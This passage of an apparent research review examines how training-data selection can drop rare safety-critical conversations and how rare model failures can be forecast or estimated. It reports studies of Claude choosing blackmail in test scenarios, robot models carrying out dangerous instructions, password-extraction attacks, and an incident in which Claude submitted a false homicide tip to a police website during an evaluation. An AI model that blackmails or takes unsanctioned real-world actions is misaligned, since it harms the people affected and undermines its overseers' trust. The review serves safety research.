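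These results are good evidence against a strong form of the third premise, that a model needs an example of every dangerous situation. A modest amount of well-written data about one kind of problem can improve a model's behavior in another. A developer who lost the mania conversations might recover some of the benefit by teaching the model why a user's safety comes before the task.

The same results suggest that distribution matching can favor less useful data. If a developer had used the blackmail tests as a target sample, a method that compares words or embeddings would have ranked the scenarios with tools and company emails far above the advice conversations, even though those scenarios were about 28 times less efficient as training data. With a limited budget, it might have dropped the advice conversations altogether. A method that compares gradients might have done better, because the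 good responses in both sets reason in similar ways, but the study did not compare selection methods.

The researchers tried a common filter in which they scored the scenarios with the reward model from Claude's training and kept those that scored well. The result was worse than the 15% in the table. They suspect that the reward model's scores were a poor measure of good behavior in this unfamiliar setting. A developer who used such a model to pick the best responses to manic users could run into the same problem.

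It is unclear how much of this carries over to emergencies in ordinary conversations. In the blackmail scenario, Claude can identify the unethical option and sometimes describes it as blackmail before choosing it, so the training had to change which option it chose. With the resignation letter, the model may never detect that anything is wrong, and practice in ethical reasoning doesn't obviously help with that. The researchers also worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they say they can't rule out harmful behavior in scenarios they did not test.

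### Robots that learned only safe tasks

A model may know that something is dangerous and still fail to act on that knowledge. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this in models that control robot arms using camera images and a written instruction. It uses pairs of tasks that need the same movements but differ in one dangerous detail. For example, the robot places a power bank on a tray or on a stove, or hands a baby a toy or a knife.

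Four models were fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, with no dangerous instructions in the data. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also improved at the dangerous versions. In simulation, the strongest model, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. The 33% figure understates the problem, because in 61% of the dangerous trials π0 reached the point where the harm was nearly irreversible. Many of the trials that ended safely did so only because the robot was clumsy.

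The researchers then repeated the test with π0 on a real robot arm, replacing the baby with a soft mannequin and hazards with harmless substitutes. The table shows how often π0 completed each kind of task before and after they added examples of refusal to its training data.

| Task | Safe version, before | Dangerous version, before | Safe version, after | Dangerous version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
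| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Throwing away valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The change is large, and average performance on the safe tasks barely fell. This supports the third premise, because the robots behaved dangerously unless they had examples of refusal.

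Lack of knowledge probably wasn't the cause. When Chen and colleagues asked a separate vision-language model to judge the scenes, it caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every case of throwing away or damaging property. The researchers suspect that training the robot models to move the arm led them to bypass such knowledge. Similarly, a language model could, if asked, explain what happens when someone stops taking lithium, but still write the resignation letter without mentioning those effects.

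The robot experiment is only partly comparable to selecting alignment data. The robots' fine-tuning data contained no refusals of any kind, so nothing in it indicated that an instruction could be bad. A set of 10,000 conversations selected to train a chatbot will usually still contain many refusals and warnings, even if none involve mania. The refusal examples also made up half of the robots' new training data and came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests. The experiment therefore can't show whether ten examples in 10,000 would help.

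In simulation, refusal training cut π0's completion of dangerous tasks from 33% to 4%. Most of the remaining failures involved pairs of tasks that look alike, such as handing different objects to a baby, while tasks with an obvious warning sign, like an electrical outlet, caused few problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had partly learned to react to surface features. For a case like the resignation letter, a few examples might therefore teach a chatbot to react to the word "lithium" and not to the other signs of mania.

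### Testing selection and behavior together

A direct test of the safety claim would apply distribution matching or deduplication to alignment data, record which rare cases this removed, and measure how the trained model handles them. The closest studies each cover only part of this. Nayak and colleagues did not test safety, and López-Ávila and colleagues did not test what happens when a filter removes some of their paired prompts. Islam and Surdeanu removed categories by hand from a classifier's data.

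Li and colleagues came closest to a direct test in one respect, because they ran DSIR, the word-count method for distribution matching, on fine-tuning data and then measured safety. The pool contained 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. With a safe dataset as the target, DSIR discarded 10% of the pool. An AI judge compared the resulting Llama 3 model with one trained on the full pool, and preferred the DSIR model 67% of the time on one safety test and 61% of the time on another, HEx-PHI.

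Matching made this model safer, the opposite of what the safety claim predicts. But the danger in this pool came from harmful responses, which made up a fifth of it, and matching to a safe target can be expected to remove them. At least 10,800 of the harmful examples must have remained, since DSIR discarded only 11,200 examples. The gain on HEx-PHI may not be due to matching, because ignoring tokens at random scored 65% on the same test. The experiment also did not track rare examples with good responses, so it does not answer the central question.

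A developer could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. With the pool of 100,000 conversations, it might go as follows:

1. Label the 100 mania conversations and check that their recorded responses are good.
2. Select 10,000 conversations with the method under test, and count how many of the 100 survive. Suppose 2 do.
3. Make a second subset by swapping 8 ordinary conversations for 8 of the lost ones, so that it has the 10 that a random draw would be expected to keep.
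4. Make a third subset that contains all 100.
5. Train the same model on each subset several times, and test every version on new conversations with manic users.

The difference between the first two subsets would show how much the selection method raised the failure rate compared with a random draw. The third would show whether such examples help at all. About 300 test conversations per subset would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 per subset. Both numbers would need to be larger to account for chance differences between training runs.

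The first two subsets might well produce the same result. Ten conversations are only 0.1% of the training data, and the successful interventions by Kutasov and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues used far more. If ten examples teach the model almost nothing about mania, then a method that keeps only two of them does no extra damage, and the loss came from cutting 100 to 10. The third premise would then count against small budgets in general more than against distribution matching or deduplication.

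## Detecting failures too rare for a test set

The fourth premise is that tests resembling everyday use do not reveal the loss to developers who don't already suspect a problem. A developer who suspects a problem with manic users can test for it directly, as in the experiment at the end of the previous section.

### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails on a share $p$ of queries, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random tests is $(1-p)^n$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, this chance falls to 5% when

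$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the model answers 10 million queries a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day.

Random tests reveal even less about a specific emergency. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of mania, 3,000 random messages have a 74% chance of containing none. Suppose the model mishandles 20% of such messages, the invented figure from the first section. It would then fail this way on 0.002% of all messages, or 200 times a day, and the developer would need about 150,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing one such failure. Someone also has to recognize the failure. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one good response in 1,000, those 150,000 tests would produce about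 150 false alarms and 3 real failures.

Suppose that data selection doubled the failure rate on these messages from 20% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer would need about 1.2 million random tests of each version of the model, but only about 80 if every test involved a manic user. The fourth premise is therefore very plausible for random tests but much less plausible for targeted ones. An average score can stay flat while expected harm rises. Worst-class accuracy would also reveal the problem, but only if someone had made these conversations a separate class.

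### Test sets that share the training filter

A larger test set does not help if it has the same gaps as the training set. This can easily happen when a developer filters or deduplicates the pool before splitting off the test set. Suppose selection reduces 100,000 conversations to 10,000 and keeps 2 of the 100 with manic users. If the developer then sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 for testing, there is an 81% chance that the test set contains neither. If selection removed all 100, no test set drawn from the remaining conversations can contain one. The rule of three then applies only to the kinds of conversation that passed selection.

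The developer can avoid this by drawing the test set from the raw pool before any selection. A random 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations would contain about 10 with manic users. Even if the model handled all 10 well, its failure rate on such conversations could still be as high as 26%. The raw pool contains some bad recorded responses, so the developer should grade the model's own answers to the prompts rather than compare them with the recorded ones.

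It is safer to group near-duplicates before splitting the data, and assign each whole group to either training or testing, than to split first and delete every training example that resembles a test example. Both methods keep a model from scoring well by memorizing copies of the test data, but deletion can remove a rare emergency from training entirely. If the pool contains 20 variants of one emergency, a test set made from a random tenth of the pool has an 88% chance of including at least one of them, and deleting everything similar from the training set would then remove the rest.

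Even the raw pool may lack a case that users will raise. If nobody collected a conversation about carbon monoxide, no test set split from the pool will contain one.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that produces no failures can still show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict how a model will behave on far more queries than a developer can test. The method starts from a query's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that a response to that query shows the unwanted behavior. A query that gets a safe response when the developer tries it once may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

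The highest elicitation probabilities matter most, and they rise with the number of queries. The quantity to forecast is an extreme quantile, the value that only one query in $n$ exceeds. With $m$ test queries, the method works as follows:

1. Measure each query's elicitation probability, either by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability of one specific response.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
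3. Take the ten highest scores. About $i/m$ of all queries should score at least as high as the $i$-th highest.
4. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$, and fit a straight line through the ten points, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$.
5. Extend the line to the point where the share is $1/n$, which gives $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert this score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises.

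The table gives an invented example with 1,000 test queries. The ten highest scores cover roughly the first two rows, and the other rows are forecasts.

| Number of queries | Score that one query exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score. No query in the test had more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a failure, but the developer should expect a million queries to include one with about a one-in-15 chance.

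Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. For misuse, meaning requests for dangerous information, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their combinations of test size, deployment size and model, forecasts were that close 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least about 3,000.

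The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give the developer false confidence.

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific response, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of failing. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses to each of 10,000 queries. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

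They also tested less adversarial conditions. They varied the instructions that set a model up as, say, a sales or medical assistant and measured how often it chose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions. Their estimates of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

### When the test lacks a kind of query

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. The assumption fails if the developer draws the test queries from filtered data.

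Suppose the 1,000 queries in the table came from a pool with no manic users, but one in 10,000 deployment queries involves a manic user and has an elicitation probability of 20%. A set of 100,000 deployment queries would include about 10 of these, so the highest elicitation probability would be at least 20% instead of the forecast 1.7%. The ten highest test scores would not reveal the error, because they all come from other kinds of query.

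Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this weakness. They told a small language model to keep a password secret, then forecast how likely the most effective prompt was to extract it. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. This is the closest available evidence on filtered test sets, but the mismatch is harsher than most filters would cause, since real deployment would include mild prompts too.

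Forecasts can also be too low without any filter. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, split them at random, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. One possible reason is that a rare kind of prompt can appear among thousands of deployment queries but not among a few hundred test queries. A small test set drawn from the raw pool has the same problem.

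They also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures, including the transport distance that some selection methods minimize, and still have very different extreme quantiles when the number of queries is large enough. A developer therefore can't rule out this error by showing that the filtered data closely resembles the raw pool overall.

The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until its failures become easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst prompts much less effective. It worked almost as well with the mismatched prompts, but only because the training included samples from the deployment distribution. A developer who doesn't know that a kind of emergency is missing won't have those samples.

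The resignation letter failure is also hard to forecast, because an ordinary request for a letter contains no warning signs for the model to miss. The elicitation probability for such requests is zero, so the developer cannot extrapolate from them, however many are tested. In the misuse tests, by contrast, every query sought the same kind of information, so the weaker attempts helped to predict the stronger ones. Forecasting might work within a set of conversations about distress, where the signs range from obvious to subtle, but the developer would first have to collect that set.

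### Estimating very small probabilities

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the related problem of estimating how often a model produces a given output when its inputs come from a fully specified distribution. They used tiny models with one to four layers and single-token outputs whose true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

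Importance sampling worked best. It draws inputs that are more likely to cause the output, then corrects for this with the same ratio of probabilities that defines an importance weight. For example, a developer could make manic users 10% of 3,000 tests instead of 0.01%. Each of those 300 conversations would get a weight of 0.001, so if the model mishandled 60 of them, the estimated overall failure rate would be

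$$\frac{60 \times 0.001}{3{,}000} = 0.002\%$$

The developer would have needed about 150,000 random tests to have a good chance of seeing even one such failure.

Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and estimates how much of it lies in the region that would produce the rare output. It was less accurate, but it does not require finding an input that causes the failure. Both approaches depend on the specified input distribution. If the developer builds that distribution from filtered data, a case that the filter removed has zero probability and contributes nothing to the estimate. To catch models that behave well only in training, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. Such a distribution would also cover emergencies missing from the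 data, but nobody has shown how to construct one for real conversations.

Work from 2026 has mostly improved the estimates and left the choice of distribution to the developer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones, just as one in a million is the product of six one-in-ten probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates rare failures without access to a model's internals, but its estimates still apply to an explicitly stated distribution of prompts. It also notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose precision when events are rare enough.

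*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate each query's risk with less computation, then forecasts the worst case on unseen queries. The test used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, split at random into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. Almost every deployment query therefore has a paraphrase in the evaluation set, so the test does not measure how well the forecast works on kinds of queries missing from the evaluation set.

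### Noticing a failure that has occurred

A test can also produce a rare failure that nobody notices for some time. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, 2026. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7.

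Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The model's instructions had prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. These accounts do not link the incident to data selection.

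## Ways to keep rare cases in the training set

The options for keeping the 100 conversations with manic users differ mainly in how much the developer must know in advance about the cases that need protection.

| Method | What the developer needs first | Main cost | How it can lose a rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | A name for each group and a label for each example | Labeling | Nobody thought of the group |
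| Coverage objectives | Features that capture what is unusual about a case | Computing features for the whole pool | The features miss the danger |
| Selection by safety relevance | Safety examples with good responses | Running or training a model on the pool | The scores favor ordinary refusals |
| Keeping minority preferences | A general reward model | Scoring every pair | A valid exception looks like an error |
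| Expert review of discards | Experts, and an order of review | Experts' time | The case never reaches a reviewer |
| Synthetic variants | One good example or description | Generating and checking text | All the variants share one example's quirks |

### Quotas

The simplest protection is to treat conversations with signs of mania as a separate stratum and reserve places for them in the training set. The developer keeps all 100 of these conversations and fills the other 9,900 places with a random draw from the remaining 99,900 conversations. The rare conversations then make up 1% of the training data instead of 0.1%.

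Weighting the selected examples can restore the original proportions. Each example gets a weight equal to the number of pool examples it represents, which is 1 for a rare conversation and 99,900/9,900, or about 10.1, for any other. The rare conversations then have 100/100,000 of the total weight, or 0.1%.

The developer may not want the weights, because they cancel the extra emphasis on cases where mistakes do the most harm. Even with the weights, the quota has some value, because the model learns from 100 versions of the situation instead of 10.

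A quota this small lowers every other conversation's chance of selection only from 10% to 9.9%. But it doesn't protect a conversation about carbon monoxide poisoning if nobody has named that stratum. If the developer fills the other 9,900 places by distribution matching instead of at random, that conversation faces all the risks of matching.

Finding the 100 conversations is harder than reserving places for them. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 90 real cases and 999 false ones, which together would fill 11% of the budget. A person could check those 1,089 conversations much faster than the whole pool, but the 10 that the classifier missed would have no reserved places. DRoP's class proportions, group DRO and FairDeDup also require someone to name the groups.

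Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested quotas by fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a few safety examples from a pool of 2,483. A language model sorted the pool into categories of harm, and the researchers drew equally from each. The table shows how harmful the fine-tuned model's responses were on a scale from 0 to 4. Without any safety examples, the score was 2.37.

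| Safety examples added | Random | Equal by category | Equal by category, only refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Quotas helped most at 150 examples and made little difference at 1,000, probably because a random draw of that size covers every category fairly well. The researchers also tried keeping the most typical examples in each category, measured by closeness to its average embedding. This worked well with 150 examples but never beat random selection with 350 or more. Even when a quota keeps a category in the training set, the unusual cases within that category can still be lost.

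The main test prompts and the harm categories both came from the BeaverTails dataset, so the tests provide little information about harms outside those categories. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on a fixed list of categories and suggest that clustering might find finer ones.

### Covering rare features

A coverage objective rewards a subset for containing many different features, including ones that nobody has named. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, developed one for images. They use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that redescribes an image as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number tends to respond to one recurring pattern, such as a type of beak or a human hand, which the researchers call a concept. If $x_i[c]$ is the strength of concept $c$ in image $i$, the score of a subset $S$ is

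$$F(S) = \sum_c \log\left(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i[c]\right)$$

The inner sum is the subset's total support for a concept. Because of the logarithm, each addition raises the score less than the one before. Suppose a developer applied this to conversations and had not yet selected any with the concept "stopped taking medication". Adding one with a strength of 1 would raise the score by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the subset already had a support of 99 for "formal letter", one more letter of the same strength would add ln(101/100), or about 0.01. The method repeatedly adds whichever example raises the score most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible score.

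On its own, this objective would also favor corrupted images with strange features. The researchers therefore replace $x_i[c]$ with

$$\tilde{x}_i[c] = x_i[c] + \beta \sum_{t:\ i \in N_k(t)} a_{ti}\, x_t[c]$$

The sum runs over every image $t$ that has $i$ among its $k$ nearest neighbors. The term $a_{ti}$ is their similarity, scaled so that the similarities between each image $t$ and its neighbors add up to a fixed total, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. An image that is not among any other image's nearest neighbors gets no bonus. This guards against isolated errors, but a data pool's only conversation about carbon monoxide would also get no bonus.

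The table shows results when each method kept 10% of the images. The first two rows give worst-group accuracy and the last two give average accuracy. Submodular distribution matching (SDM) also uses concepts from a sparse autoencoder, but it selects images to match a target distribution.

| Dataset | Random | SDM | *Mind the Tail* | Best of eight other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 52.3% | 61.0% | 68.6% | 60.5% |
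| Spawrious | 63.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 74.6% |
| NABirds | 35.6% | 37.5% | 42.9% | 39.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 21.9% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 26.0% |

Coverage beat matching on all four datasets at this budget. But on Spawrious, which like Waterbirds tests whether a model relies on misleading backgrounds, coverage was not the best method at any budget from 10% to 70%.

Images of human hands in NABirds, a set of bird photographs, come close to being a rare case. Only 160 of the 23,929 training images prominently showed one. Random selection kept 20 of them and the new method kept 60. Accuracy on test images with prominent hands rose from 28.6% with random selection to 51.4% with the new method. The two subsets also differed in other ways, so the extra images of hands may not explain the whole gain.

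Too much emphasis on the tail reduced accuracy. Removing the neighbor term lowered accuracy on NABirds from 42.9% to 37.9%, and ranking images only by the rarity of their concepts lowered it to 33.1%, which is worse than random selection.

In the Waterbirds experiment, 18.8% of the images in the coverage subset broke the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on land, compared with 4.0% in a random subset. When the researchers drew images at random but matched the coverage subset's group sizes, worst-group accuracy was 63.7%, so group sizes alone account for about 70% of the coverage subset's gain over random selection. Choosing the most difficult images within the same quotas gave only 52.2%. A developer with reliable labels may get most of the benefit by setting a quota for each group and filling it at random.

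It is uncertain how well this would work on conversations, because the formula adds up concepts separately and has no explicit term for unusual combinations. For example, letters, medication, poor sleep and business plans may each be common in the pool but suggest mania only when they appear together. The Waterbirds dataset gives some reason for optimism, because its rare groups are also combinations of common things.

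### Giving unfamiliar behavior more examples

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, give a theoretical reason why rare cases may need more than a proportional share of the data. They treat fine-tuning as a contest between the right behavior and its rivals, in which pretraining has already favored some over others. The prior barrier is

$$B = \ln\frac{\text{initial support for the strongest rival}}{\text{initial support for the right behavior}}$$

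Their bound calls for about $8B/\varepsilon$ more examples when $B$ is positive than when it is zero, where $\varepsilon$ is the average evidence each example provides against the rival that is hardest to rule out. Suppose a model initially favors, by 100 to 1, simply writing the resignation letter over mentioning the user's medication. Then $B$ is about 4.6, and with an illustrative $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the bound calls for about 74 extra examples. The bound gives a sufficient number under the theory's assumptions, so fewer might be enough.

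The PASS selection method groups a set of reference examples into concepts, estimates the barrier for each concept from the model's own answers, and selects more training examples for concepts with high barriers. Each additional example for the same concept counts for less. With 5,000 examples from a pool of about 301,000, Mistral 7B averaged 51.5 across five general skills, compared with 49.3 for random selection. With 10,000 examples, another model scored 65.6 with either method.

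Dividing the budget by barrier beat an equal split among the five skills by only 0.26 to 0.56 points. These gains are averages over knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, truthfulness and multilingual questions, so they do not show whether the rarest concepts improved or whether the model became safer. PASS also takes its concepts from the reference examples, so it cannot give extra places to an emergency that is missing from those examples.

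### Selecting examples for their effect on safety

A developer can also rank safety examples by how much a particular model needs them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, do this in three steps:

1. Give the model each harmful request in the safety pool and record its response.
2. Measure how strongly both this response and the recorded safe one resemble a refusal. This refusal score is higher when the model's internal states are closer to those for typical refusals than to those for typical harmful answers.
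3. Keep the examples with the largest gap between the two scores.

An example therefore ranks low if the model already refuses the request. The researchers fine-tuned models for seven tasks, such as mathematics and translation, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning with two pools of safety data.

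| Model and safety pool | No safety data | Random | Equal by category | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | 20.24% | 59.23% | 27.89% | 13.70% |
| Llama 3 8B, Aegis | 20.24% | 7.50% | 6.04% | 4.31% |
| Mistral 7B, BeaverTails | 78.75% | 88.31% | 71.72% | 62.43% |
| Mistral 7B, Aegis | 78.75% | 37.77% | 32.90% | 29.96% |

Both models were less safe with random examples from BeaverTails than with no safety data, which the researchers attribute to noisy examples. DataRx and the category quotas were restricted to refusals of harmful requests, while the random draw was not. Comparing the last two columns is therefore fairer, and DataRx still did better in all four rows.

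DataRx would never include the resignation conversation among its candidates, because the user asks for nothing harmful and a good response is not a refusal. The underlying idea could still help if a developer ran the current model on the 100 conversations and gave priority to those where it misses the signs of mania. But a large gap between the recorded response and the model's own doesn't show that the recorded response is better. The gap will also be large if the recorded response needlessly refuses a harmless request.

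In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) selected 700 of about 40,000 safety examples to train models that reason before they answer. They used a small classifier on the models' internal states and found that some models appear likely to refuse while reasoning, but that this likelihood drops sharply just before the answer. They kept the examples with the largest drop. After training on these, attacks on two models succeeded 3–6% of the time, compared with 19–38% before training and 1–2.5% after training on all 40,000.

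Safety was comparable in absolute terms, but two to six times as many attacks succeeded as with the full dataset. The researchers did not test 700 random examples, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed. Their score can also miss cases like the resignation letter. If the model never recognizes the danger while reasoning, there is no tendency to collapse, and the example ranks low.

Two other methods learn a weight for every example. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to select safety examples whose effect lasts even if a user later fine-tunes the model on harmful data. It simulates a training step on the weighted examples, then a step on harmful ones, and adjusts the weights to keep the error low on 200 validation examples. The researchers used it to select 5,000 of 11,604 safety examples, trained a model on them, and then fine-tuned that model on data that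 was up to 30% harmful. The model gave unsafe answers to 61.58% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 65.12% for random selection and 62.08% for the full set.

Selection took 3.87 hours and saved 1.75 hours of training, so it saves time overall only if the developer trains on the subset at least three times. The 200 validation examples also limit which rare cases selection can protect because, like any small target sample, they will probably include no conversation about mania.

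In *SEAL*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) rank ordinary fine-tuning data by how well a model trained on it fits a trusted safe dataset. They kept 80% of a pool in which about a fifth of the examples were potentially unsafe. On a set of harmful requests, an AI judge preferred the resulting Llama 3 model to one trained on the full pool 69.29% of the time. The figure was 56.31% for random selection and 53.95% for DSIR.

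SEAL's gains seem to come from removing bad examples. When the pool was already harmless, SEAL scored 52.58% on the same requests, slightly below random selection at 53.48%. SEAL therefore helps with harmful data but does not specifically protect rare valid conversations. When the researchers trained another model on only 20% of the original mixed pool, random selection improved safety about as much as SEAL did, without the 14 to 20 hours needed to train the selector.

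The safety tests in these studies consist mostly of requests that a model should refuse. HEx-PHI, which several of the studies use, consists of overtly harmful instructions. Some other tests contain requests that disguise the user's intent, but they are not designed to measure whether a model notices an emergency in an innocent request. The results are good evidence that a small, well-chosen set can preserve common refusals, but weak evidence that it can cover many kinds of rare emergency.

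### Keeping preferences that a general model rejects

A developer can keep the preference pairs that a general reward model disagrees with instead of removing them. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train reward models on the preferences of people in seven countries, including Chile and New Zealand. It keeps only the pairs in which the general model gives the country's preferred response less than a 50% chance of being the better one, because the other pairs teach the model little that it doesn't already know.

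Some disagreements are still errors, so the researchers also gave each pair the weight

$$W = \min\left(1,\ e^{(r_+ - r_-)/\beta}\right)$$

where $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the general model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $\beta = 1$, a pair has a weight of 0.61 if the general model scores the rejected response 0.5 points higher, and 0.05 if it scores it 3 points higher. The table shows how often the trained models agreed with people in each country, averaged over the seven.

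| Training data | All test pairs | Test pairs on which the country and the general model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 62.12% | 27.37% |
| Disagreeing pairs only | 46.87% | 63.01% |
| All pairs, weighted | 61.13% | 18.21% |
| Disagreeing pairs only, weighted | 62.72% | 40.57% |

Training only on the exceptions made the model much worse overall. Adding the weights fixed this, and the model still did better on the exceptions than one trained on all pairs. The overall gain did not hold for a larger reward model, which scored 61.36% with this combination and 62.86% when trained on all pairs.

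The weights could be harmful in safety data. If a general reward model misses the signs of mania in the lithium pair, it may score the polished letter 3 points higher. The correct preference then gets a weight of only 0.05 because of the model's error. Oh and colleagues studied differences in opinion, which may have no right answer, but a clinician can say which response in the lithium pair is better. A large disagreement is therefore a good reason to ask a clinician.

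### Reviewing what the filter discarded

Selection leaves out 90,000 of the 100,000 conversations. Having one person review each of them would cost $9,000 to $63,000 in total, at the annotation costs the Skywork reward-model team reported. Clinicians would cost more, and many alignment pools are much larger, so a developer usually has to decide what to review first.

Reviewers who started with outliers would see conversations with unusual wording or subjects, some valid and some garbled. They would probably miss the resignation letter, which is not an outlier. A developer could also send them pairs on which reward models strongly disagree, conversations that a safety classifier scored as slightly suspicious, and a random sample of everything else.

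The random sample recovers very few rare cases directly, but reviewing it can reveal a type of emergency that nobody had named. Suppose selection discarded 98 of the 100 conversations with manic users. A random 3,000 of the discards would include about three of them on average and would have a 96% chance of including at least one. A reviewer who recognized the problem could then search the whole pool for similar conversations and create a quota for them. This works only if there are enough cases, because a single conversation about carbon monoxide would have a 3% chance of appearing in the sample.

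Experts will also reject some valid examples, since even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed. If two experts reviewed each example, and each wrongly rejected a quarter of the valid ones independently of the other, keeping every example that at least one of them approved would retain about 94% of the valid ones. This would double the cost of review and let more bad examples through.

### Synthetic variants

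When the pool contains too few examples of an emergency, a developer can have a language model write more. Pham and colleagues took harmful requests with unsafe responses from BeaverTails and had GPT-4o mini replace the responses with refusals. Generating about 3,000 new examples this way cost roughly $0.70. Models trained on samples of these examples were safer at every sample size than models trained on random safe examples from BeaverTails.

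In that experiment the requests stayed the same and only the responses were synthetic, so the examples kept the variety of the original requests. Generating 20 whole conversations from one is riskier. All 20 might mention lithium, a resignation letter and a friend's restaurant, and the model could learn those details instead of the pattern of symptoms. If the original response contains bad advice, the variants may repeat it. Deduplication may also remove most of the variants later.

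The way a model rewrites the data also matters. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of rewriting on three models, using safety examples from two pools, Aegis and the noisier BeaverTails. Rewriting the examples in the style of the task data made all three models safer than using randomly chosen originals, whichever pool the examples came from. Having the model being trained rewrite the responses helped with BeaverTails but made all three models less safe with Aegis.

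The developer can vary every detail that should not affect the response, so that the generated conversations don't all repeat one example's quirks. One user might want a loan application instead of a resignation letter, take a different medication, or write in short fragments. The developer can also generate contrasting conversations in which the same details are harmless and the model should write the letter, such as one with a user who takes lithium as prescribed, sleeps well and wants to change jobs. A clinician should check samples of both kinds, since a model that misses the signs of mania may also portray them poorly.

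### Over-refusal

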